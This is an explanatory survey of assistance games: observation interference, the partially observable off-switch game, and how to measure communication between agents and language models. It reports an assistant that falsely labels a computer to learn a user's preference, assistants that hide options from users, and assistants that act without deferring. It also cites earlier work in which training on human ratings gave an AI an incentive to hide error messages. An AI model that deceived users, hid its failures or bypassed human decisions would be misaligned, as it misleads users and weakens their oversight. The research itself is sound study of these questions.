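A robot can also act so that the human's ordinary behaviour is informative. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022), the robot announces its rule at the start of each round, and the human then responds. In one example, the robot unlocks doors in a maze for a human who is heading for a target that the robot doesn't know. If only one route is open, the human's path reveals little. But if there are eight possible targets, the robot can open the doors so that a left turn leads to four of them and a right turn to the other four. A human who takes the shortest path then halves the possibilities, so three such rounds are enough to identify the target.

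Kleine Büning and colleagues show that the robot can learn the reward efficiently if its choices have a large enough effect on how the world responds to the human. They cover humans who respond perfectly and humans who make random mistakes. The human must understand the robot's announced rule well enough to respond to it, but doesn't have to teach.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) avoids estimating θ, since even a slightly wrong estimate could lead the robot to do harm. Its robot instead tries to increase the human's *empowerment*, roughly how much the human's actions affect what happens later. In the maze, such a robot might open as many doors as it could. This would help the human reach any of the targets but would not reveal which room the robot should tidy.

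The methods that infer θ assume that the human already knows what they want. *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper* points out that people are often still finding out. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies perhaps the simplest game of this kind, in which the human learns the value of several options by trying them and the robot sees only the human's choices. In simulations, a robot with the right model of how the human learns improved the results for all four imperfect learning rules tested. A robot that assumed the human already knew the best option and only occasionally slipped would mistake a restaurant someone tried out of curiosity for their favourite, and it could do worse than no robot.

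## Assistance games in which the assistant also holds information

In the games of the last section, both players saw the same world and only the human knew θ, so the assistant had no facts of its own to report. Real assistants often know things their users don't. A coding assistant, for example, may have read a long error log that the user never opened. Each player is then both a sender and a receiver.

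*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines a *partially observable assistance game*, which covers the case where the assistant also holds information. The game works like CIRL, except that after each step each player gets their own observation, which may reveal only part of the world state. A player's rule can use only that player's own observations and past actions, plus θ for the human. CIRL is the special case in which both players see the whole world state and each other's actions.

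Each player's observations can depend on the other's actions, so the assistant can influence what the human sees. The game is also much harder to solve than CIRL. In general, finding the optimal joint policy is as hard as the team problem that Pynadath and Tambe studied.

### Hiding options to convey information

Emmons and colleagues ask whether an assistant that shares the human's payoff would ever withhold information from the human. In one example, the human wants to install one of ten versions of CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics chips. The human asks the computer for a list of the available versions but doesn't know which are compatible with the machine's other software. The assistant knows which versions are compatible but not which are available. It cannot send messages, but it can remove versions from the list before the human sees it. The human then tries to install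 one version, and both players earn 1 if it is available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

The assistant should remove every incompatible version from the list. If versions 1 and 2 are available, and versions 2 and 3 are compatible, the human sees only version 2 and installs it. Neither player could have found it alone. In the formal game, every combination with at least one usable version is equally likely. A human who sees the full list then picks a working version about 53 percent of the time, while one who sees the shortened list always does.

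Emmons and colleagues call an action *observation-interfering* if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the reward but given the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone who doesn't know the state could produce the second from the first, but not the first from the second. Removing a version is therefore interference, because anyone could shorten the full list but nobody could restore the missing entries from the shortened list alone. Every optimal joint policy in this game requires this interference.

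The assistant conveys which versions are incompatible by removing them. A human with the full list could ignore those versions only if they already knew which ones they were. Removing them can therefore help without breaking the rule that extra information cannot hurt players who share a payoff, because that rule assumes the players can ignore it. If the assistant has no private information, the human can work out what it would have hidden and disregard it. Emmons and colleagues prove that in this case some optimal joint policy involves no interfering actions.

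Emmons and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that installs CUDA on a remote machine where logging is off. The installation works half the time. If the human then runs an experiment, both players earn 1 if the installation worked and lose 2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment has an expected payoff of −0.5, so the human doesn't run it and both get 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, the human runs the experiment only after a success, and the expected payoff is 0.5. The optimal assistant therefore exposes its own failures. By contrast, in earlier work they cite, training an AI on human ratings gave it an incentive to hide error messages.

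The shortened list no longer counts as interference if we judge the assistant's whole rule instead of single actions. Emmons and colleagues say that a rule interferes at the *policy level* if, at some step, another rule with the same effects on the world and the reward would give more information to a human who knows which rule the assistant follows. The CUDA assistant doesn't interfere by this test, because a human who knows that it removes exactly the incompatible versions can tell that everything left on the list will work, which the full list would not reveal.

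"Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games" proves that every such game has an optimal joint policy without interference at the policy level. In the proof, the assistant's rule at each step is the optimal one that leaves the human least uncertain about the world. If another rule had the same effects but were more informative, the human could discard the extra information and act as before, so that rule would also be optimal. It would also leave the human less uncertain, which contradicts the choice of the first rule.

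An assistant can also interfere at the policy level by doing nothing. For example, an assistant that knows a door is locked can show this to the human by visibly trying the handle. If trying the handle has no other effect, an assistant that doesn't try it is withholding information.

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's rule can still form accurate probabilities about the world. Real users may not know the rule. A user who takes the shortened CUDA list at face value will choose a working version but may wrongly conclude that version 1 is unavailable. That mistake is harmless if the game ends with the installation, but it could mislead a user who later sets up a different machine.

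### Short-sighted and error-prone humans

The theorem about whole policies assumes that the human follows their part of the optimal joint policy. If they don't, the assistant may have other reasons to interfere.

One reason is to find out what a short-sighted human wants. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, a human chooses one of two computers for a job, and the assistant later chooses a computer for them. Some computers are built for graphics chip (GPU) work and others for work on ordinary processors (CPUs) made by Intel or AMD. The human cares a lot about whether they get GPU or CPU and a little about whether they get Intel or AMD, but the assistant knows neither preference. A good first choice is worth 1 and a good second choice is worth 10.

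Suppose the first two computers are both CPU machines, one Intel and one AMD, and all combinations of preferences are equally likely. The human picks their favourite make and earns 1. The assistant learns nothing from this about whether they want a GPU, so it must guess later and earns 5 on average, for a total of 6. Now suppose the assistant falsely labels one computer as a GPU machine. The human chooses by their stronger preference, which is between CPU and GPU, and so reveals it to the assistant. They get the make they like only half the time, but the assistant's later choice is always right, so the total is 0.5 + 10 = 10.5 on average.

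Unlike the shortened CUDA list, this label gives the human false information, and the assistant interferes at the policy level too. An honest joint policy can also earn 10.5 if the human chooses the first computer to mean "I prefer GPUs" and the second to mean "I prefer CPUs", whichever make they like. But people are unlikely to give up the computer they want to follow a code nobody has taught them.

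If the human can tell the assistant which kind they prefer, the total rises to 11 because they can still pick their favourite make. A channel from the assistant to the human would not help, since the human holds the missing information. Emmons and colleagues prove that if both players can report everything they know, some optimal joint policy avoids both kinds of interference, and the human can take what they see at face value. They still think the example matters, because asking the human before every decision would be cumbersome. But a single question would be enough in this example, and the game does not model how a user would react to discovering the false label.

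The assistant may also withhold details from a human who makes mistakes. Suppose the human must choose between two flags, or settings, for a computer command. One flag is worth nothing and the other is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can provide a full manual with the exact values or a summary that shows only which flag is better. The human follows the same noisy rule as in Fisac and colleagues' cooking game, with β = 1, so they make more mistakes when the options seem close in value. After reading the summary, they value the better flag at 4, the average of 1 and 7.

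| What the human reads | Wrong choice if the better flag is worth 1 | Wrong choice if it is worth 7 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full manual | 27% | 0.1% | 3.86 |
| Short summary | 1.8% | 1.8% | 3.93 |

The summary does slightly better because the human can't tell from it when the choice hardly matters. The calculation does not include the length of the document, although Emmons and colleagues describe the manual as easier to misread. If β is below about 0.77, the manual is better, because such a human makes many mistakes after reading the summary, and the manual at least makes the difference between the options obvious when a lot is at stake.

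The players have no private information in this example, so the assistant cannot solve the problem by reporting what it knows. The result depends on how people actually make mistakes, and Emmons and colleagues leave tests with human subjects for later work.

### How much should the assistant hide?

When the assistant hides an option to pass on what it knows, the human may lose useful information of their own. Emmons and colleagues measured this trade-off with a simulated human who chooses one of five products. Each product has two qualities, both drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The human sees only the first quality. The assistant knows the second quality of some products and can hide a fixed number of products before the human chooses. Its best rule is to hide the products with the lowest second quality, counting any quality it doesn't know as 0.5.

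The plotted results come from 30,000 simulated games for each setting. We can calculate the averages exactly for humans at the two extremes of reliability. A fully reliable human always picks the visible product with the highest first quality, and a fully unreliable one picks a visible product at random.

| Products hidden | Unreliable human, assistant knows 2 | Reliable human, assistant knows 0 | Reliable human, assistant knows 2 | Reliable human, assistant knows 5 |
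|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

With an unreliable human, the assistant should hide four products and in effect make the choice itself. With a reliable human, it should hide nothing if it has no private information, one product if it knows two of the second qualities, and two or three if it knows all five. In the simulations, hiding products also helped more when the human was less reliable or the assistant knew more.

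Hiding products conveys less information than reporting their qualities. If the assistant knew all five second qualities and could report them, a reliable human could add up the two qualities of each product and earn 1.48 on average. Hiding products achieves a little over half of the gain from reporting. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant can report everything it observes, some optimal joint policy includes no interfering actions. They warn that a long report takes time to read and that the human may misunderstand it, so an assistant that can send text might still do better by hiding some options.

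### What economists know about extra information

Extra information can harm players whose interests differ. Suppose two players guess the colour of a card, one after the other. Each gets 2 if they name the same colour; otherwise, the one who is right gets 6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player should name a different colour from the first, and each earns 3 on average. When both have seen it, they both name the true colour and earn only 2 each.

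*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) mentions another case, in which a player who moves second does worse because it has seen the first player's move. In *The positive value of information*, Neyman (1991) objects that such examples compare the equilibria of two different games. He argues that both situations should be put inside one larger game, and shows that if only one player becomes better informed, that player is then no worse off in equilibrium.

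Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*, study games in which, given what the players know, one combination of payoffs is at least as good for every player as any other possible combination. They prove that some equilibrium gives the players these payoffs, and that no equilibrium with less information gives any player more. Common-payoff games meet the condition, because the outcome that is best for one player is best for all.

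Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010), in *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests*, ask when one way of distributing information among players who share a payoff is better than another. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) adapt an example from this work. The example shows why it is not enough to compare how much the players know between them.

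Suppose a human and an assistant each see one of two tossed coins. Running a program gives both players a payoff of 2 if the coins differ and −1 if they match. The assistant can run the program, stop it for a payoff of 0, or leave the decision to the human. In one of the best joint policies, the assistant runs the program when its coin shows heads and otherwise leaves the decision to the human, who runs it only if the human's coin shows heads. The average payoff is 3/4. Now suppose the assistant sees nothing, and the human learns only whether the coins differ. Together they know less than before, because neither knows what either coin shows. Yet the average payoff rises to 1, because the assistant can leave every decision to the human, who runs the program only when the coins differ.

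Lehrer and colleagues' theorem excludes changes like this one, which combine what the two players saw. It states that one arrangement is at least as good as another, whatever the payoffs and the prior, exactly when we can produce the second from the first by blurring each player's observation separately. The blurring may depend on a shared coin toss that is independent of the state. Garber and colleagues apply the theorem to games with this structure.

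In these theorems, the players receive their information before they act and cannot change what the other sees. In the CUDA game, the assistant first learns something itself and then chooses what the human sees, so the human can learn more from a shorter list.

### Acting alone or asking the human

The coin example also raises the question of when an assistant should leave a decision to the human, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied in 2017 using the *off-switch game*. An assistant can take an action, switch itself off, or wait while the human decides whether to allow the action. Suppose the action is worth 2 with probability 0.6 and −4 with probability 0.4, and only the human knows which. Acting earns −0.4 on average and switching off earns 0. Waiting earns 0.6 · 2 = 1.2 on average, because the human allows the action only when its value is positive. A rational human who knows everything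 the assistant knows can always decide at least as well as the assistant, so the assistant never has a reason to prevent the human from switching it off.

In Garber and colleagues' *partially observable off-switch game*, the human no longer knows everything the assistant knows. Each player sees part of the state, and the assistant then acts, waits or switches off as before. In their main example, the human wants to delete some files. The human's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the human knows which. The assistant has code that suits either version 1.0 ("legacy" code) or version 2.0 ("modern" code), and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the common payoff from running the code, and not running it earns 0.

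| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human learns nothing about the code. On version 1.0 the average payoff from running it is −1, so the human refuses, and on version 2.0 the average is 2, so the human agrees. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The assistant does better if it runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. The human keeps the same rule, refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0. The two now gain 3 when the assistant runs legacy code on version 1.0, which the human would have refused. The expected payoff is now (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and Garber and colleagues report that this is the only optimal joint policy. By waiting for the human's decision, the assistant also tells the human that the code is modern.

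| Who decides | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| The assistant always decides alone | 1/2 |
| The assistant always waits for the human | 1 |
| The assistant runs legacy code and waits with modern code | 7/4 |
| One player reports what it knows and the other decides | 2 |

The last row follows from a general rule. A player whose observation reveals everything relevant that the other player knows can decide alone without lowering the best payoff, even if they don't know the whole state. The assistant can therefore always wait when the human is the better-informed player, and never needs to wait when it is better informed itself.

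A full report from either player gives the other enough information to choose correctly. If the assistant says whether the code is legacy or modern, the human can approve it exactly when it suits the operating system. If the human instead reports the operating system's version, the assistant can make the same choice. Both arrangements earn 2, so neither is better in terms of payoff.

### When more communication means less deference

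The assistant sometimes waits less often as the human learns more. Garber and colleagues give a variant of the file example with three versions and two kinds of code, A and B, where all six combinations are equally likely.

| Operating system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version, the assistant should always wait, and the human should agree to run the code if the version is 2.0 and refuse otherwise. The expected payoff is 1. If the human sees the whole number, the human should agree if the version is 1.1 or 2.0, and the assistant should run code A at once and wait only with code B. The payoff rises to 4/3, but the assistant now waits half as often. The human's extra knowledge lets the two run the code in a better set of cases, but with these payoffs they can do so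 only if the assistant sometimes acts alone.

Taking information away from the assistant can also make it wait less. In another of Garber and colleagues' examples, an assistant that can tell whether there are "some" bugs or "many" asks before fixing them when there are some, and fixes them without asking when there are many. If it can't tell which is the case, it does best to fix the bugs without asking in both cases.

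A limited message channel can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues show this with a game in which the assistant knows which of three types of update it has and the human knows which of four machines will receive it. In their published version, two joint policies tie for the best payoff when the assistant has two messages, and in one of them the assistant still always waits. The table rescales their payoffs and raises one slightly to break the tie. All twelve combinations are equally likely, and not installing the update earns 0.

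| Machine | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Second | −20 | 10 | −2 |
| Third | −20 | −20 | 3 |
| Fourth | 20 | 20 | 20 |

With no messages, the assistant should always wait, and the human should agree only on the fourth machine. This earns 60/12 = 5. If the assistant can send one of two words, it should use one for update 1 and the other for update 2, and wait in both cases because a mistake on either update loses 20. It should install update 3 without asking, since a mistake there loses only 2. The payoff rises to 79/12, or about 6.6, but the assistant now waits in only two thirds of cases. If it always waited, two updates would have to share a word, and the best payoff would be 78/12.

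With a third word, the assistant can report everything, so it can go back to always waiting, and the payoff rises to 83/12, or about 6.9. Extra words never lower the best payoff, but the assistant may defer less with an intermediate number of words than with either fewer or more. In Garber and colleagues' general version, the type of update that the assistant handles alone can be as common as we like, so it may go from always waiting to almost never waiting.

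### Applying these results to real assistants

Garber and colleagues assume that the players have exactly the same payoff and both know the rules of the game, that the human is rational, that asking is free, and that the game lasts one round. In the file example, it is easy to drop the assumption that asking is free. If each question lowers the payoff by c, the best rule yields 7/4 − c/2, because the assistant asks half the time. Deciding alone yields 1/2, so the assistant should stop asking once c exceeds 2.5.

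A human might also fail to notice what the assistant reveals by asking. Garber and colleagues study a human who ignores the assistant's choice to wait and decides only from their own observation. Extra information can then lower the payoff. Suppose there are two kinds of code, A and B, and three machines that might run it. Either kind earns 1 on machine 1 and loses 4 on machine 3. On machine 2, A earns 2 and B loses 3. All six combinations are equally likely, and the assistant knows the kind of code.

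If this human knows which machine they have, they agree to run the code only on machine 1, because running it on machine 2 loses 0.5 on average, and the expected payoff is 1/3. If they know only whether they have machine 3, they agree on both of the other machines, because the average payoff across those two is 0.25. The assistant can then wait with code A and switch off with code B, which earns 1/2. An assistant that could choose what this human sees would therefore hide the difference between machines 1 and 2. It would not need to if the human understood that the assistant asks only about code A.

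Both papers use constructed examples to prove that certain behaviour can be optimal. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. Real assistants may also fail to find the optimal policy, because even in Garber and colleagues' one-round game, deciding whether any joint policy reaches a given payoff is NP-complete.

Assistants already control much of what people see; chatbots that search the web and return only a summary are one example Emmons and colleagues mention. Their theorems don't show that a particular omission helps the user, because that depends on a shared payoff and on what the assistant knows. Emmons and colleagues suggest that an assistant could tell users when it has hidden something and let them override it. In the CUDA example, it could show only the compatible versions, with a note that it has left out the others and a link to the full list. The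 user would still find a working version and would not mistake a hidden version for an unavailable one.

The shared payoff is the most important assumption. Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff in the model may leave out some of what the human cares about. In the file example, suppose that running legacy code on version 2.0 also does damage worth 10, which the human knows about but the assistant's payoff omits. The assistant still runs legacy code without asking, and the true expected payoff is (3 − 11 + 5)/4 = −3/4. If it always waited, the human would refuse every time and get 0. If it reported the type of code and let the human decide, they would still get 2, because the human would never run legacy code on version 2.0. When a full report is possible, this is a reason for the assistant to report and the human to decide, even though the reverse arrangement has the same expected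 payoff in the model.

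## Judging whether communication works

Suppose a captain prepared for the right route on 60 percent of nights. He may understand some of the sexton's signals, or he may ignore them all and always prepare for water. To find out which, a tester needs to know what the players could have earned, whether each player uses the messages, and whether a better code exists.

### Three benchmarks

The tester should start by working out three payoffs:

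- U₀, the best expected payoff without messages, which is the largest value of Σ μ(s) · u(a, s) for any single action a;
- U_C, the payoff of the best code for the available channel;
- U_F, the payoff under full information, which is Σ μ(s) · max u(a, s), with the best action chosen separately in each state.

When messages are free, U₀ ≤ U_C ≤ U_F. The share of the possible gain that the players have achieved is

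(observed payoff − U₀) / (U_C − U₀).

In the earlier example with four states and two messages, where the rarest state pays 10, U₀ is 1.0, U_C is 1.4 and U_F is 1.9. A pair that earns 1.3 has achieved 0.3/0.4, or 75 percent, of the gain possible with two messages. A better code could add another 0.1, but the remaining 0.5 requires more messages.

Rare states with high stakes make the average observed payoff unreliable. The code worth 1.3 earns 10 on one night in ten and at most 1 on the others, so an average over 100 nights has a standard error of about 0.29, which is too large to distinguish 1.3 from 1.0 with any confidence. If possible, the tester should present each state deliberately, record the average payoff in each, and weight each average by the state's prior probability.

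In large problems, U_C may be infeasible to compute. The best code a search has found then gives a lower bound on U_C, and U_F gives an upper bound.

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, recommend estimating U₀ by training another pair without a channel rather than switching off the channel after training, because a neural network may fail on unfamiliar input even if the messages never contained anything useful. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) raises a similar problem for teams of language models, where deleting one agent changes the input to every agent that reads its messages.

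*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) builds such benchmarks into its tasks. The facts that all the models share favour a wrong option, and the models can identify the right one only by combining the facts that each holds alone. Low accuracy before the discussion shows that the models need to talk, and the accuracy of a single model with all the facts shows how well the group could do.

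### Measuring signalling and listening

Lowe and colleagues distinguish *positive signalling*, in which a player's messages depend on what it sees or does, from *positive listening*, in which messages change what the partner does. We can measure both with *mutual information*,

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂[p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))],

which is the number of bits that X reveals about Y. It is zero when the two are independent.

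For signalling in the lantern game, X is the state and Y is the message. If the sender also acts, the tester can calculate *speaker consistency*, the mutual information between the sender's message and its own next action. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) gives a broader version that compares the message with the sender's whole history of states and actions.

A record of which actions follow which messages can fail to show that a player is listening. Suppose the sexton and captain swap the meanings of their signals every other night to confuse the British. Over many nights, each action, land or water, follows one lantern exactly as often as it follows two, so the mutual information between lanterns and actions is zero, even though the captain reads every signal correctly.

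The tester should instead change the message and keep everything else the captain sees the same. Let q(m) be the probability with which the tester shows message m, and let p(a) = Σ q(m) · ρ(a|m) be the resulting probability of action a. The *causal influence of communication* is

Σ q(m) · ρ(a|m) · log₂[ρ(a|m) / p(a)],

where the sum runs over messages and actions. The tester calculates this separately for each situation the receiver may be in, then takes the average.

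Lowe and colleagues set q(m) to the probability that the sender would send m in that situation. A sender who never randomises then scores zero, however closely the receiver listens. The table therefore weights both lantern signals equally. Water again has probability 0.6.

| Sexton | Captain | Signalling (bits) | Listening (bits) | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land → one, water → two | One → land, two → water | 0.97 | 1 | 1 |
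| Land → one, water → two | Always water | 0.97 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Always one | One → land, two → water | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Land → one, water → two | One → water, two → land | 0.97 | 1 | 0 |

The scores in the last row are as high as those in the first, even though the captain is wrong every night. These measures can show which player isn't using the messages, but only the payoff shows whether the players agree on what the messages mean.

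*Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023) measures listening in a way that is closer to the payoff, by how often a player first makes a wrong decision and then corrects it after receiving messages. For this test, a captain could write down his plan before looking at the steeple. The tester should also count the nights when the signal changes a correct plan to a wrong one.

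### When players only appear to communicate

Lowe and colleagues showed that signalling can appear even when neither player acts on the messages. They trained pairs of neural networks on games in which each player had two, four or eight actions. Every round had new random payoffs, which both players could see. The players exchanged messages and then acted at the same time.

The messages seemed informative because they helped to predict the sender's next action, a property called speaker consistency. But speaker consistency hardly changed when the researchers replaced every message with a random one before it arrived.

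| | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker consistency, normal messages | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Speaker consistency, scrambled messages | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Speaker consistency, separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Games in which messages had almost no influence | 89% | 98% | 99.9% |

The cause was the design of the networks. Each player used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message, so the two were correlated even if the message part had no training. With separate networks, most of the correlation disappeared. (The influence scores in the paper have a minimum equal to the logarithm of the number of messages, instead of zero, so the last row counts games within 2 percent of that minimum.)

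The experiment shows that speaker consistency alone is poor evidence of communication. In the number-guessing networks described earlier, which had a common task, senders also kept varying their symbols when the receiver had no use for them. But the experiment doesn't show that partners with a common payoff tend to ignore each other, because its players had different payoffs and each could largely predict the other's action without a message.

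Some researchers have since made signalling part of the training objective. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds a term that penalises the sender when the randomness of its messages in a given situation differs from a target. A high signalling score then partly reflects this training, so the tester should rely more on measures of listening and payoff.

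Later tests also replace messages with realistic substitutes. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, studied language models that pass on their internal numerical states instead of text. They compared the receiver's accuracy with no message, with a message about a different question, and with the right message. This splits the total effect into two parts:

right message − no message = (wrong question's message − no message) + (right message − wrong question's message).

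On a set of maths problems, the message lowered the accuracy of the model Qwen3-4B by 1 percentage point. A message about a different question lowered it by 6.17 points, and replacing that message with the right one raised it by 5.17. Comparing accuracy only with and without the message would have missed both effects. With a larger model, the corresponding estimates were +3.96 and −2.29 points, though from only 60 problems. Zhang and Emu also let the receiver write a message to itself with the same amount of computation, to check whether it needs a separate sender.

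### Looking for a better code

If the payoff is below U_C, the tester can check whether either player could gain by changing their own rule. The possible gains are

g_S = max U(σ′, ρ) − U(σ, ρ) for the sender, and

g_R = max U(σ, ρ′) − U(σ, ρ) for the receiver,

where σ′ and ρ′ range over all possible rules. If either gain is positive, that player can improve the code alone. But both gains are zero in every equilibrium, including partial pooling and babbling, so no test of this kind can tell a poor equilibrium from the best code.

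The tester therefore has to change both rules at once. In the partial pooling code with three states, there are six ways to change the sexton's message in one state and six ways to change the captain's response to one message. Of the 36 combinations, two raise the payoff from 2/3 to 1. In one of them, the sexton shows two lanterns for land and the captain reads two lanterns as land.

Searching only small joint changes can also fail to find a better code. In the earlier costly-lamp example, lighting the lamp only for land is slightly better than lighting it only for water. To switch to the better code, the sexton must reverse his signals for both routes and the captain must reverse both responses. Changing only one signal and one response lowers the payoff from 0.88 to 0.6 or less.

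Splitting and merging messages is a more systematic way to search. Let W(T) be the most that the states in a set T can contribute to the expected payoff if they share a message:

W(T) = max over a of Σ μ(s) · u(a, s), summed over the states s in T.

Splitting T into T₁ and T₂ gains W(T₁) + W(T₂) − W(T). Merging T with another set T′ loses W(T) + W(T′) − W(T ∪ T′). If there is a spare message, the players can make any split that gains something. Otherwise, they should look for a split that gains more than some merger loses.

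This method improves the code worth 1.3, in which one message covers A and D and the other covers B and C. Separating A from D gains 0.4 + 1.0 − 1.0 = 0.4 but would require three messages. Merging A with B and C brings the number back to two and loses only 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.3. Together, the changes raise the payoff by 0.1, to the maximum of 1.4.

The tester can also restart learning several times and compare the final payoffs. If one run ends with a higher payoff than the others, the others have settled on inferior codes. Even if all the payoffs are equal, every run may have missed the best code. Barrett's simulated urn learners failed in about 59 percent of runs with eight states. At that rate, five independent runs would all fail about 7 percent of the time, and ten would all fail about 0.5 percent of the time.

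### Testing with new partners

To find out whether a code works with anyone except the pair that learned it, the tester can use cross-play between separate training runs. If J(S, R) is the payoff of sender S with receiver R, the cross-play score of runs 1 and 2 is

½ · [J(S₁, R₂) + J(S₂, R₁)].

The tester compares the cross-play score with the self-play scores J(S₁, R₁) and J(S₂, R₂). If half of all runs of the lantern game settle on each of the two signalling systems, every self-play score is 1, but the average cross-play score is 0.5.

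The choice of pairings can distort the result. Wolski and colleagues found that three of the eight runs of one program were noticeably weaker than the rest. If all eight runs play each other, at least one of those three appears in 18 of the 28 pairings. When the researchers estimated the margin of error, they used each run in only one pairing with another run to keep the results independent.

Hu and colleagues describe cross-play as an easier alternative to testing with people. If players from separate training runs of one method fail with each other, they are unlikely to succeed with players trained in another way. In *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2023), players that had learned to exchange messages did particularly badly with partners trained by a different method. A low cross-play score matters less if the players will never change partners.

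Anyone testing language models should also vary the wording of the game. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" in Cat & Dog with a red and a blue light, GPT models removed the wall more often and two smaller models less often. Translating the game into German also changed some models' choices, although the payoffs were the same.

Good results with a copy don't guarantee good results with people. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, had partners take turns describing abstract figures for each other to identify. Each pair saw ten figures five times, and both partners learned the result after every turn. The researchers kept data from 109 people and used GPT-5 as the AI partner.

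| Pair | Correct, first block | Correct, last block | Average length of description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | Fell from 20 words to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | Fell from 58 words to 56 |
| One person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% | About 30 words in the last block |

People mostly used comparisons such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 relied more on geometry. In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to use short comparisons too. Its descriptions became as short as people's. The mixed pairs became somewhat more accurate but still did clearly worse than pairs of people, so the length of the messages wasn't the main problem.

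Training may help more than instructions. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), a speaker model was trained to be both understood and brief, and human listeners understood it more accurately as its messages got shorter. The people only listened, so the test doesn't show whether the model could also learn to understand a person's descriptions.

### Symptoms and checks

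| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff near U₀, and messages don't vary with the state | The sender is babbling | Pair the receiver with a sender that uses a known code |
| Payoff near U₀, but messages vary with the state | The receiver ignores the messages | Change the message and keep everything else the same |
| Payoff below U₀ | The players disagree about meanings, or the receiver trusts bad messages | Replace the receiver's rule with a best response to the sender |
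| Payoff below U_C, but neither player can improve alone | A poor equilibrium | Split and merge messages, and restart the learning |
| Payoff at U_C but well below U_F | Too few messages, or too much noise | Add messages or repeat them |
| Payoff falls after early success | A player has changed the code | Compare the rules in early and late rounds |
| Good self-play but poor cross-play | An arbitrary code | Relabel the messages and pair more training runs |
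| Good results with copies but poor results with people | Different habits of description or interpretation | Let people both send and receive |

### Language models as senders and receivers

There is still little controlled evidence on language models in common-payoff games. *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the closest tests of a Lewis game. Two copies of gpt-5.4-mini played 200 rounds. In each round, both saw four objects drawn from a set of eight, and the sender had to identify one of them with a string of meaningless symbols. Both models were then told the right answer. They could see the previous 20 rounds, and in some versions each also kept a private notebook.

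Without messages, the receiver would be right 25 percent of the time. Even four messages are enough for a perfect score, because the players could number the four objects alphabetically and send the correct object's number. The table shows accuracy in the last 50 rounds.

| Possible messages | With notebook | Without notebook | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 54% | 54% | 8 |
| 25 | 87% | 75% | 3 |
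| 64 | 76% | 58% | 3 |

With a notebook, the players achieved about 39 percent of the possible gain with eight messages and 82 percent with 25. Eight messages were already enough, so the difference must come from how well the players learned to use them. With eight messages, runs either reached at least 66 percent accuracy or stayed at 56 percent or below. Talebirad and colleagues suggest that spare messages let the sender repair an early clash by moving one object to an unused message. With only eight, both players have to find the one message the clash left unused.

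Most of the errors came from the senders. Most senders used six or fewer different messages for the eight objects, while receivers did nearly as well as the best fixed way of reading those messages would have done. Some senders with notebooks also gave old messages new meanings late in the game. These findings come from one small model, and the researchers ran most of the other channel sizes only once.

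Language models can also rely too heavily on messages from other models. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five receiver models questions from five benchmarks, along with evidence such as retrieved passages. Each receiver answered with no message, with another model's answer, or with that answer reversed. Both models had the same task, but this was a single exchange about a question rather than a repeated game with an agreed payoff.

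In 2,667 cases, the receiver could answer correctly from its own evidence. The message led it to a wrong answer in 297 of them, or 11.1 percent, and the rate reached 32 percent for one combination of receiver and benchmark. In 77 of the 82 changed answers that the researchers checked, the receiver had copied the sender's wrong answer. Telling the receiver to give priority to its own evidence didn't reduce the problem.

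These receivers often failed to ignore wrong messages, but removing all messages would lower their accuracy. On three benchmarks, removing wrong messages raised accuracy by 1.7 to 10.9 points, while removing correct ones lowered it by 20.7 to 25.4 points. Gong and colleagues estimate that a filter is worthwhile on one benchmark only if at least 66 percent of the messages it removes are wrong, and on another only if at least 94 percent are.
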